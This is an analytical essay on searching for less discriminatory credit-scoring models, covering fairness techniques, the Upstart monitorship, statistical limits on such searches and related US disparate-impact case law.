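**Adversarial training** uses two models. One predicts default, and the other, the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the first model's scores. The developer trains the first model to predict default accurately while making the adversary's predictions as inaccurate as possible. One engineer in the interviews said that a version of this technique had far more effect than drop-one analysis. *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, from the online lending platform Upstart, presents the technique as the company's own approach to finding alternatives, though a company's description of its product is weak evidence of how well it works.

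Penalties and adversaries both need group data during training, even though the finished model does not take group as an input. Many lenders avoid them for fear that using group data this way would count as disparate treatment. Some even forbid model developers to see any group data. An engineer described developers who were told only that their model had failed a disparity test and that they must change it, without seeing the results that would have shown them how. Another firm gave developers automatic estimates of the disparity but limited how many they could get, because enough estimates would indirectly reveal the group data.

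### Proving that no better linear model exists

None of these techniques can show that there was nothing to find. If a lender trains 5,000 models and M0 has the smallest gap, a better one may still exist. Gillis and colleagues solve this problem for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and approve everyone whose total is high enough. Their method looks for the weights that

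- minimise the gap between groups,
- keep the false negative rate at or below the baseline's, plus an allowance *ε*, and
- keep the false positive rate at or below the baseline's, plus a similar allowance.

The program marks each applicant with a 1 if the model would make a mistake about them and a 0 otherwise, so it counts mistakes directly instead of approximating them with a smooth function. A solver then divides the possible models into branches. For each branch, it calculates a lower bound on the gap of any model in it, and it discards the branch if it has already found a model with a gap smaller than that bound. It finishes with the best model it found and a lower bound on the gap of every possible model. If the best model's gap equals that bound, no linear model that meets the same conditions on the same data has a smaller gap. If no model meets the conditions, the solver can prove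 that too.

Gillis and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, with two kinds of baseline and three lending conditions, for a total of 18 audits. The baselines were logistic regression (a linear model) and random forests (which combine many decision trees). In 14 audits, the solver certified its answer within the one-hour limit, often in minutes. They measured disparity as the difference between groups' false negative rates. The table gives the results for logistic regression under standard conditions, first on the data the solver searched and then on people not in that data.

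| Dataset and groups | Gap in searched data, before and after | Gap among new people, before and after | False positive rate among new people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data, 10,459 people, short credit files and others | 13.9%, 3.3% | 10.2%, 2.3% | 11.6%, 12.6% |
| German credit data, 1,000 people, men and women | 12.3%, 0.0% | 6.9%, 4.7% | 34.4%, 62.3% |
| US income data, 32,561 people, men and women | 0.9%, 0.0% | 4.7%, 4.3% | 1.2%, 1.1% |

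The FICO result is the most impressive, although a short credit file is not a protected characteristic. Gillis and colleagues used it because lenders' internal audits sometimes treat it as a proxy for one. The alternative narrowed the gap, but both its error rates among new people were about one percentage point higher than the baseline's. On the German data, the alternative refused far fewer people who would have repaid, but most lenders would reject it because it also approved 62% of those who would default. The alternative narrowed the gap among new people in 15 of the 18 audits.

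The certificate covers one kind of model, one set of inputs and one dataset, so another kind of model might do better. It could still help a lender defend a linear scorecard. Challengers could also use the method. In *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, a summary of the work for lawyers, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) point out that an auditor could work from the baseline's performance figures alone, without seeing the model, so the lender could keep it secret. But the auditor would also need records of similar applicants that include their group and whether they repaid, and outsiders seldom have those.

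### Comparing different kinds of model

A lender with little money for a search can begin by comparing a few standard types of model. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) tested five on American mortgage applications from 2021. They compared an error rate for white and Black applicants, a measure called equal opportunity. The gap was 24 percentage points for random forests, 14 for naive Bayes (which treats every input as independent evidence), 11 for a single decision tree, 6 for logistic regression, and 5 for nearest neighbours (which copies the outcomes of the most similar past applicants).

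Random forests were also the most accurate, with a median accuracy above 67%, so a lender using them would face a trade-off. Naive Bayes was the least accurate of the five and had more than twice the gap of logistic regression. A lender using it could have improved on both measures by switching to logistic regression, without complicated optimisation.

Public mortgage records do not include defaults or credit scores, so Samad and colleagues trained the models to predict whether a lender had approved or denied each application. They assumed that every approved loan was repaid and that every refused applicant would have defaulted. A model that is accurate on this target has learned to copy past lenders' decisions, including any bias in them. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the type of model affects the gap than that any particular type suits a mortgage lender.

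The researchers, several of whom work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, also report an earlier project that adjusted mortgage models during training so that the groups' results followed similar patterns. They say this cut racial disparities in approvals by 13% and lowered borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

### How much performance a lender must give up

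Suppose the lender keeps searching and finds M2, which approves 520 people from A and 480 from B. Of those 1,000 people, 54 default.

| | M0 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved from A | 600 | 550 | 520 |
| Approved from B | 400 | 450 | 480 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Defaults | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| Lender's earnings | $500 | $500 | $460 |

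An applicant from B could argue that M2 almost closes the gap while losing 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The lender could reply that M2 reduces its earnings by 8%. Both figures are correct, and American law does not clearly favour either argument.

In 1988, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* that a less discriminatory alternative had to be equally effective and that its cost was relevant, but she spoke for only four justices. A majority adopted her view in *Wards Cove* the next year. Congress overrode that decision in 1991 and told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, when it was unclear. Some courts have since required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough. The federal housing department rejected the "equally effective" wording in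 2013. It said in 2020 that firms need not bear materially greater costs, and in 2023 that some added cost does not rule out an alternative, as Hays and colleagues recount.

Regulators have sometimes expected lenders to give up revenue. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) investigated Honda's and Toyota's finance companies, it objected to a policy that let car dealers add to a borrower's interest rate. It identified three other policies, each of which would have reduced the companies' revenue. Black, Koepke and colleagues treat this only as a clue to how much regulators expect of lenders, because the bureau did not formally present the policies as less discriminatory alternatives.

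Without a rule, firms set their own tolerances. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), which compares disparate-impact law with the consumer-protection ban on unfair or deceptive practices, lists three common ones. The table applies these three and the strictest approach from the interviews to M2.

| Tolerance | Would M2 qualify? |
|---|---|
| No loss of performance at all | No |
| Within one or two percentage points of the baseline | Yes on accuracy |
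| Within the range of uncertainty around the baseline's performance | Yes, because 54 defaults is well within normal variation |
| Better than the firm's previous model | Depends on the previous model |

The third answer depends on how much the number of defaults varies by chance. If each of M0's 1,000 approved applicants has a 5% chance of defaulting, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. Anything from about 37 to 63 defaults would be unsurprising.

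Several companies in the interviews were "0 change" firms, which accepted no loss in performance. One participant described developers who would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because the baseline had 0.50. The participant added that firms may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. It is hard to see why a firm that tolerates such a loss as a model ages should reject it when an alternative narrows a gap between groups. Firms may tolerate the slippage because retraining is expensive, but switching models before launch costs much less. Fair-lending staff could only advise, and executives decided whether to adopt the alternative or accept the legal risk of keeping the original.

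### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public record of such a disagreement concerns Upstart, whose lending models use information such as borrowers' education as well as their credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December, although nobody had sued, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let a civil-rights law firm, Relman Colfax, act as an independent monitor. Upstart gave the firm access to its model and data.

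Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports no quantitative evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though the monitor could not rule out proxies that the model built by combining inputs. Some groups paid higher interest rates, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold for a meaningful difference. The monitor did find that Upstart approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate.

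The monitor then searched for alternatives by trying different subsets of the inputs and different training settings. It judged each candidate by Upstart's own measure, which uses predictions of default and early repayment to estimate the cash a loan will bring in. Because performance estimates are uncertain, the monitor calculated a range around the baseline's figure and treated any candidate within it as good enough. It found an alternative it believed was viable, with a smaller gap for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished, according to Relman Colfax's page about the case. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart use the search method on its new and future models, but did not recommend the alternative itself.

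Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not that standard, which it said would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. The monitor was not persuaded, although it accepted that a court might require an alternative model to equal the baseline's measured performance. It warned that under such a requirement lenders would rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory model, however elaborate their testing. The two sides still disagreed when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

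The monitor's reasoning is sound for a lender the size of the one in the example, which could not reliably tell M0 from M2 by counting defaults. But the range shrinks relative to the number of defaults as the data grow. A lender with 100 times as many applicants would expect M0 to produce between about 4,870 and 5,130 defaults and M2 to produce 5,400, so M2 would fail even though the trade-off between the two models is the same. If sampling error alone sets the range, the largest lenders, whose models affect the most people, would have the least duty to accept a small loss. A fixed allowance, such as half a percentage point of accuracy, would treat large and small lenders alike, but someone would have to justify the number.

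### Who has to search

The monitor needed most of two years, even with the company cooperating. An applicant who sues would usually have less data and money, and the company would be opposing them. Black, Koepke and colleagues cite the case as a reason to make the company do the searching. They argue that a firm's justification for using a model with a disparate impact should include evidence that it first made a reasonable search for less discriminatory ones. On their argument, M0 was not necessary if the company could have found an equally accurate model with a smaller gap through reasonable effort. Developers also already train and compare many models, so checking each one for disparity adds little work.

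Black, Koepke and colleagues find support in older cases. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court held that a practice is a business necessity only if no acceptable alternative would serve the purpose as well with less racial impact. Other appeals courts followed. Then in *Albemarle*, the case about the paper mill's tests, the Supreme Court said workers could show that such an alternative existed after the employer had justified its tests. Black and colleagues argue that this gave workers another way to win without removing the employer's earlier burden to show that no such alternative existed. The 1978 guidelines on employment tests also told employers to look for alternatives when validating a test, and in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) an appeals court still made the employer show that other measures would not have worked.

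Under their proposal, the applicant from B would first prove the gap. The lender would then have to show that M0 serves a real need, justify its measure of performance, and produce records of its search, including why it stopped and why it rejected any alternative it found. The lender could not count money already spent on M0 as a cost of switching. It would have to make any change that paid for itself, follow practices that research has shown to work, and make a greater effort if the gap was larger. Even if the lender met this burden, the applicant could still win by finding a model the lender had missed.

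An obvious objection to making employers address less discriminatory alternatives in their own defence is that Title VII makes the worker demonstrate the alternative. It would be odd for Congress to require both. In 2013 the housing department gave a practical reason for putting this burden on the challenger, which was that it spares both sides from having to prove a negative. Critics of mandatory searches also say the searches could go on forever, though Hays and colleagues have developed a statistical rule for when to stop retraining.

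The proposal partly avoids these objections because it requires a reasonable effort to find an alternative, not proof that none exists, and still lets the worker identify one. It still seems a strained reading of Title VII, since an employer with no record of a search would lose even if the worker could not point to anything better. It is more convincing as a proposal for new legislation or for lending, where the credit statute does not set out the three steps and regulators have changed their position several times. In its fair lending report for 2023, the CFPB told lenders to have a process for considering a range of less discriminatory models. It has since removed disparate impact from its credit regulation, although courts have consistently read the statute to cover it.

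That reversal could affect lenders' behaviour more than who bears the burden in court. The people Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed said they searched mainly because bank examiners expected it, and that lawsuits worried them much less. A lawyer at one institution said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

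## What a search for alternatives can prove

A search for alternatives can lead to wrong conclusions whether or not it finds a better model. If the lender's search finds M1, which earns as much as M0 and has half the gap between groups, an auditor might conclude that the lender could have avoided half of M0's gap. If the search finds nothing, the lender would say that M0 was the best it could do. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves four limits on what a search can achieve and suggests a way to work within each.

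### Alternatives that work only on past applicants

A perfect alternative is easy to design after the fact. Suppose the lender built M0 from 2,000 old records and then used it on 2,000 new applicants. A challenger who has both sets could propose a rule that approves every old applicant who repaid, refuses every old applicant who defaulted, and approves all the new ones. This rule is 100% accurate on the old records and has no gap in approval rates among the new applicants. A court could not easily check its accuracy on the new applicants, because loans take years to repay and the people M0 refused have no loans. Laufer and colleagues use this rule to prove that such an alternative always exists if no two applicants have identical records.

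No court would accept that rule, but there is no clear line between it and an ordinary model, since a flexible enough neural network can also memorise its training data. A search can also mislead without memorising. Suppose a challenger trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 20 percentage points. In a sample of 1,000 people from each group, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the 100 measurements were independent, the smallest would be about 14.5 points, although none of the models is better than M0. Measured gaps vary less when the models are tested on the same applicants, but the smallest will still tend to understate the true gap.

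Testing on set-aside records normally catches this, but by the time a case reaches court, both sides may have seen all the records. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a revised version of the paper, therefore defines an alternative by its projected performance. It must be reasonable to expect the alternative to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. This is easiest to judge when the two models are of the same type. If the lender chose a simple model because it had little data, and the challenger offers a complex neural network that does better on the same data, the court has to decide whether the improvement would hold up on new data.

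The court also has to decide which data to use. Suppose two models looked identical during development, the lender picked one, and data from later applicants showed that the other had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court can fairly judge whether the lender did something wrong only from the data available during development, but that all the data is the best guide to which model the lender should use from now on. They do not resolve the conflict between these aims. A court could reduce the conflict by ordering the lender to switch models without penalising it for the original choice.

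Laufer and colleagues measured how often an honest search misses the least discriminatory model. They retrained a model up to 100 times, picked the version with the smallest gap on one set of people, and tested it on another. With decision trees and census data on income, the chosen model's gap was 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's. It had the smallest gap of all the candidates on the new people 73% of the time. On the much smaller German credit dataset, this method did not reliably reduce the gap, and the chosen model had the smallest gap about 1% of the time, no better than picking at random. The researchers therefore warn against punishing a firm for having considered and rejected a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Such a penalty would also give lenders a reason to avoid searching, or to keep no records of their searches.

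An auditor who still has unseen records can run a formal test. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) split the records in two, using one part to find an alternative and the other to measure it. They assume that no alternative improves on the current model by a chosen amount, and drop that assumption only if chance is unlikely to explain the result. They repeat the process and use the median result, with a threshold twice as strict as usual, because an analyst could otherwise keep splitting the data until one split gave the desired answer. Using data on the hospital software that predicted patients' costs, they found that large improvements in fairness were possible without losing accuracy.

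If the test finds no alternative, the search may have been poor or the sample too small. The test also requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. M1 would fail because the lender's accuracy would drop from 74% to about 70% for group A, although it would rise from 76% to about 80% for group B.

### How small the gap can be

A model can have no gap even when the groups default at different rates, though a lender might argue otherwise. In the example, 80% of A and 60% of B would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, so it would have a gap of 20 points and earn $1,400. The cheapest way to close the gap would be to refuse 200 people from A who would repay, which would cost $200. Approving 200 people from B who would default would cost $1,800. A model with no gap can therefore earn up to $1,200.

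Laufer and colleagues prove the general version. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good applicants it approves minus *λ* times the share of bad applicants it approves, where *λ* reflects how costly defaults are. A model with no gap can be as useful as the current one only if the current one scores no higher than

*U** = 1 − min[*n*<sub>A</sub>/*n*<sub>+</sub>, *λn*<sub>B</sub>/*n*<sub>−</sub>] × (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>).

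*n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the sizes of the groups, *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the groups' repayment rates. For the lender, *λ* is 5,400/1,400, or about 3.86, and *U** is $1,200/$1,400, or about 0.857. A lender earning $1,300 would have to keep a gap of at least 10 points. M0 earns only $500, so different default rates alone do not force it to have a gap.

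This defeats one of the lender's arguments but doesn't show that a better model is available. The calculation assumes a decision-maker who knows who will repay, and real inputs may not identify those people accurately enough to come close to $1,200.

### Why the best alternative is hard to find

The lender could also say that finding the least discriminatory model would take too long. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is true in general. They show that anyone who could always find a better model quickly could also solve a famously hard puzzle, which is to pick some numbers from a list so that they add up to zero. In the list 5, −3, 8, −2, −9, the answer is 5, −3 and −2.

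The puzzle becomes a lending problem if each positive number stands for that many applicants from A and each negative number for that many from B, all of whom would repay. Applicants from the same number have identical records, so a model must approve all of them or none. Adding applicants who would default makes the groups the same size. A model that approves someone, rejects every defaulter and has no gap in approval rates must then pick numbers that add up to zero. Five numbers allow 31 combinations, but 50 allow more than a quadrillion, and no known method is fast for every list. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete.

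The search becomes manageable if the lender can ignore very small improvements. Laufer and colleagues' method finds an alternative whenever the gap could shrink by a set proportion, in a time that grows roughly with the cube of the size of the problem. With M0's gap of 20 points and a tolerance of 10%, it would find an improvement whenever a model with a gap below about 18.2 points could earn as much. The method assumes the lender knows each kind of applicant's true chance of repaying, which real lenders must estimate, but the difficulty of finding the very best model is still a poor excuse for missing a much better one.

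### Alternatives that leave applicants worse off

A model can meet the usual definition of a less discriminatory alternative and still hurt the people it is supposed to help. Suppose the lender finds M3, a very cautious model that approves 320 people from A and 280 from B, with five defaults in each group.

| | M0 | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from A | 600 | 320 |
| Approved from B | 400 | 280 |
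| Ratio of selection rates | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Defaults | 50 | 10 |
| Lender's earnings | $500 | $500 |
| People in B who get a loan and repay it | 380 | 275 |

M3 earns as much as M0 and satisfies the four-fifths guideline, but it refuses 120 more people from B. Whether B is worse off depends on how much a default hurts a borrower. If a default harms a borrower *w* times as much as a repaid loan helps, B's total benefit is 380 − 20*w* under M0 and 275 − 5*w* under M3, so M3 is worse for B whenever *w* is below 7. The lender loses nine times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, so it has more reason than its borrowers to be this cautious. In a starker example from Laufer and colleagues, an alternative closes the gap by cutting approvals from 100% to 20% in one group and from 30% to 20% in the other.

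One proposal is to require an alternative to serve the applicants' interests as well as the lender's. Nobody knows the exact value of *w*, but an alternative that is better for applicants at two values is provably also better at every value in between. If *w* is probably between 1 and 4, an auditor needs to check only 1 and 4. M3 is worse for B at both values.

The condition should apply to group B separately. M2 gives loans to 80 more people from B, but it would fail a condition covering all applicants together, because four fewer people repay and four more default. Laufer and colleagues left the welfare result out of their revised paper. But current law gives a court little reason to notice the problem, because M3 meets the lender's needs and narrows the gap.

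### When two models are equally effective

M2 has 54 defaults per 1,000 loans and M0 has 50. If the two sets of borrowers were independent samples, the difference would have a standard error of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 1,000 × 0.054 × 0.946), or about 9.9 defaults. The difference of four is about 0.4 standard errors, which is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the models are equal. The data are consistent with M2 having anywhere from 12 fewer to 20 more defaults per 1,000 loans than M0.

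A court would therefore need to choose a tolerance, the number of extra defaults that is acceptable, and decide who has to prove that M2 is within or outside it. The table assumes that M2's default rate stays four per 1,000 higher in a larger sample, and uses one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| Extra defaults allowed per 1,000 loans | 1,000 loans per model, lender must prove M2 exceeds the limit | 1,000 loans per model, challenger must prove M2 is within it | 100,000 loans per model, lender must prove | 100,000 loans per model, challenger must prove |
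|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | M2 qualifies | M2 fails | M2 fails | M2 fails |
| 5 | M2 qualifies | M2 fails | M2 qualifies | M2 fails |
| 10 | M2 qualifies | M2 fails | M2 qualifies | M2 qualifies |
| 25 | M2 qualifies | M2 qualifies | M2 qualifies | M2 qualifies |

With 1,000 loans, the outcome depends almost entirely on who loses when the data are inconclusive. There is a good argument that it should be the lender, since only the lender can collect more data. But then a model with 64 defaults would also qualify at a tolerance of zero, although it would cut the lender's earnings from $500 to $360. A fairer rule might require the measured difference to be within the tolerance, and then make the lender prove that the true difference exceeds it. At a tolerance of five, M2 would qualify and the model with 64 defaults would not.

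The lender can reduce the uncertainty by comparing only the applicants whom the models treat differently. M2 must drop at least 80 borrowers from A and add at least 80 from B. If it makes no other changes, and four of the 80 from A and eight of the 80 from B would default, the standard error falls to about 3.3, and the difference becomes 1.2 standard errors. The selective labels problem arises again here, because M0 refused the 80 people from B. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this kind of incomplete data and includes a test that starts by assuming no alternative exists, so the challenger bears the uncertainty.

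The same choice arises in measuring the gap between groups. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) offers two ways to decide whether a gap exceeds a preset tolerance. One limits false accusations and suits formal findings, and the other limits missed violations and suits early screening. A lender checking its own model should probably use the second, because a false alarm only leads to more testing.

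### When to stop retraining

A lender that has retrained its model 100 times can always be told to try once more. Hays and colleagues treat this as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone decides after each attempt whether another is worth the cost. The developer fixes a training procedure that includes some randomness, and considers only models that meet its business needs. It then specifies three things:

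- the cost of training one more model,
- the value it places on narrowing the gap by one point, and
- the acceptable chance that the guarantee is wrong, such as 5%.

How long a lender should search depends on what each new model costs and how much the lender values narrowing the gap. If a model costs $50 to train and test, and the lender values each point of reduction at $500, it should keep searching as long as it expects the next model to narrow the gap by more than 0.1 points.

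The lender can't know that expected improvement, so the method calculates an upper bound on it. After *t* models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

1 − ((*t* − 1)/*δ* + 1)<sup>−1/(*t* − 1)</sup>,

where *δ* is the acceptable chance of error. The gap cannot fall below zero, so the improvement cannot be larger than the current best gap. Multiplying the two gives the bound. If the best model so far has a gap of 10 points and *δ* is 5%, the bound is about 4.4 points after 10 models, 0.74 after 100 and just under 0.1 after 1,000, which is where this lender could stop. The formula is cautious. On average, the chance that model 101 is the best so far is only about 1%, while the formula allows for 7.4%. This caution covers unlucky sequences, and lets the developer check the bound after every model without weakening the guarantee.

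The guarantee also assumes that chance inflates each new best model's score at least as much as the previous one's, so that real improvements are no larger than measured ones.

To test the rule against a known answer, Hays and colleagues treated each of their public datasets as a whole population, drew samples of 3,000 people, and trained 5,000 models for each combination of sample and method. The gap between groups often varied by about 20 points from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The rule generally led to training tens more models than necessary, and it did worse with logistic regression and on the mortgage data. A version that estimated likely improvements from the data was no better. Training about 4 million models cost roughly $165.

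These datasets are much smaller than a large lender's, and Hays and colleagues expect retraining on larger ones to cost more and produce less varied results. The certificate also covers only repeated runs of the same procedure, not a different target or new inputs. Because retraining is so cheap, the number of models a lender has trained is weak evidence of effort. An auditor should ask why the lender valued a point at $500. At $50, it could have stopped after about 70 models.

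### Estimating what a larger model could do

An applicant who sues usually can't train thousands of models, or even one as large as the lender's. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to show that a better model exists without building it. The method estimates the frontier, the best performance any model of a given size can achieve at each gap. If the lender's model is far from the frontier, another model should be able to perform as well with a smaller gap.

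The challenger would need some test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the lender's model and of how much data it learned from. With these, the challenger would:

1. train several small models with different fairness penalties,
2. measure each one's prediction error and gap, and trace the frontier through the best of them,
3. fit a formula to that frontier, and
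4. put the lender's model size and amount of data into the formula to estimate the frontier for large models.

This works because, in the formula, the frontier keeps its shape and moves down as models grow. The part that depends on size is *C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *C*<sub>2</sub>/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of training records. The exponents *α* and *β* are often about 0.5. If *α* is 0.5, a model 100 times as large would have a tenth of the error caused by its limited size. The formula has seven unknown constants, so a challenger could fit it with as few as seven small models, though more would be better.

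Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because the small models probably fall short of the true frontier and the formula gives an upper limit on the error. If so, the lender's model is at least as far from the frontier as the estimate suggests. But this depends on the formula being right, and they tested it only on data for 10,000 made-up people, varying the size of the model but not the amount of data. The formula fitted the results well, but several sets of constants fitted about equally well, and these could give different answers for a much larger model. The formula also measures performance by a standard training error, which may not track the lender's profits.

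I expect a court to want more than this estimate before finding a lender liable, and Cen and colleagues accept that they cannot predict how courts would respond. They suggest that the estimate could at least support a request for access to the lender's model and data, which seems the better use for now.

### What a search record should contain

The Upstart monitorship shows why outsiders need records they can check. When the company rejected the monitor's standard for alternatives, it offered an alternative of its own that it said could substantially reduce approval disparities. The monitor did not validate that claim, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*. A useful record would let someone outside the company repeat the work:

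| Part of the record | What the lender writes down | What a third party can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which applicants it used, how it split them, how it estimated their groups, and what it assumed about people it had refused | Whether any final test records also appear in the training data |
| Standards | The measures of performance and disparity, the tolerance, the smallest improvement worth adopting, and the reasons for each | Whether the lender set them before it saw any results |
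| Candidates | The code, inputs, settings, seed and results of every model, including those it rejected | Whether retraining gives the same results |
| Stopping | The cost of a model, the value of a narrower gap, the bound when it stopped, and what it did not try | Whether the bound is correct, and whether an untried approach does better |
| Final test | Approvals, defaults and wrongly refused applicants in each group, with margins of error | Whether the chosen model beats M0 on unseen records |
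| Decision | Who chose the model, when, and why they rejected the others | Whether the reasons match the standards |

The lender should use the final test records only once. If it tests ten models on them and keeps the best, the records become part of the search. Before the search begins, it could give the records and a dated copy of its standards to an outside auditor, so that it cannot adjust the tolerance after seeing M2.

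A third party can check the lender's log by retraining a random sample of the models. If 5% of the entries in a log of 1,000 models were false, retraining 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. This would not reveal models that the lender had left out of the log. To make those easier to spot, the training software could number each run automatically and use that number as the seed, so that a deleted run would leave a gap in the sequence.

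## Whether choosing a model to narrow a gap is itself discrimination

To find M1, the lender has to sort its past applicants by race, compare how each candidate model treats the groups, and choose partly on the result. M1 then rejects 50 people from group A whom M0 would have approved. One of them could sue for disparate treatment, arguing that the lender chose M1 because it approves more people from B and fewer from A, and that a lender that ignored race would have kept M0 and made the loan.

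If that argument succeeds, the lender could face a disparate-impact claim from B for keeping M0 and a disparate-treatment claim from A for dropping it. The Supreme Court addressed the same conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about fire department promotions.

### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design the exams around what officers do. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. Under the city's promotion rule, only the highest scorers on each exam could expect a promotion soon, and none of them was Black. The city feared that minority candidates would bring a disparate-impact suit, so it threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter,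 all of whom had passed, sued.

In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam. The city had discarded them because of the race of the people who did well, and the Court held that this was disparate treatment even if the city meant to avoid discriminating. Under Title VII, an employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

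New Haven had some of that evidence. The pass rates of minority candidates were about half the white rate, far below the four-fifths guideline. But the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact, and the majority found no strong evidence of either. One proposed alternative was to count the written exam for less than the 60% that the union contract required, but the Court replied that nobody had shown the new weighting would choose officers equally well. Another was to round scores into bands so that similar scores would tie, but the Court held that adopting bands after seeing the results, to raise minority candidates' scores, would violate Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores because of race.

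The majority allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. The legal problem arises when an employer discards the results of people who studied for the test and relied on its published criteria.

Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but wrote that it had only postponed a harder question, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional. He reasoned that because the Constitution bars the federal government from discriminating by race, Congress can't require private employers to do so either, and he thought disparate-impact law often required this. Under this reasoning, a constitutional rule that binds only governments can affect a private lender. Scalia also thought the law might be defended as "an evidentiary tool" for detecting intentional discrimination.

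### Harvard's admissions and Louisiana's voting map

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants because of race is a disadvantage for others. M1 is similar because the lender approves 1,000 people under either model, so each new borrower from B replaces one from A. The 50 refused applicants would surely cite an old warning that the Court repeated, "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

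The resemblance is incomplete because Harvard's admissions officers knew an applicant's race and could give it weight, while M1 has no field for race and would give the same result for two people with the same record. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that governments may still act against the effects of past discrimination without classifying people by race.

*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) is more of a threat to disparate-impact law, although it concerned voting. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits voting rules with certain discriminatory results. The Court held that the section creates liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Challengers to a district map must also offer an alternative that achieves all the state's legitimate aims "just as well". The Court thus turned a ban on discriminatory results into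 a way of detecting intent, much as Scalia had suggested doing in employment law.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

At the request of the EEOC's chair, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, considered whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the agency interprets them. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), concludes that they are not. The office argues that nearly every hiring requirement disadvantages some group, so an employer that is liable for the resulting gap has a reason to adjust its decisions by race. In its view, even a neutral practice is intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance.

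The office does not conclude that courts must strike the provisions down. It reads them narrowly, so that a gap counts only as evidence of likely intent, and it sets three conditions:

- The employer has to show only that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school diplomas are presumptively job related.
- The worker must prove that this particular practice caused the gap, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
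- The worker must prove that an available alternative would have less impact and be equally effective, taking its cost into account.

The presumption about diplomas is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court struck down a diploma requirement. The office answers that Duke Power's history created a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Court ruled against the company despite a finding of no such intent.

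Under these conditions, the case would depend on the alternative the applicant offers. M0 would easily qualify as a rational way to avoid losses, and since it applies one function to everyone, an applicant from B could usually show that it produced the gap. The office reasons that an employer who refuses an alternative with no drawbacks probably wanted the disparity, while one who refuses a worse or costlier alternative probably had ordinary business reasons. An applicant from B could therefore win by offering M1, which earns $500 just as M0 does, but would lose by offering M2, which earns $460.

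Even M1 might fail, because the office says an applicant can't rely on an alternative whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Among the 100 applicants whom M0 and M1 treat differently, the estimated difference in defaults is zero, plus or minus about five, and the 50 from B never had loans to repay. A lender could call most alternatives debatable on evidence like that. The office cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective, but Congress overrode the decision on this point in 1991.

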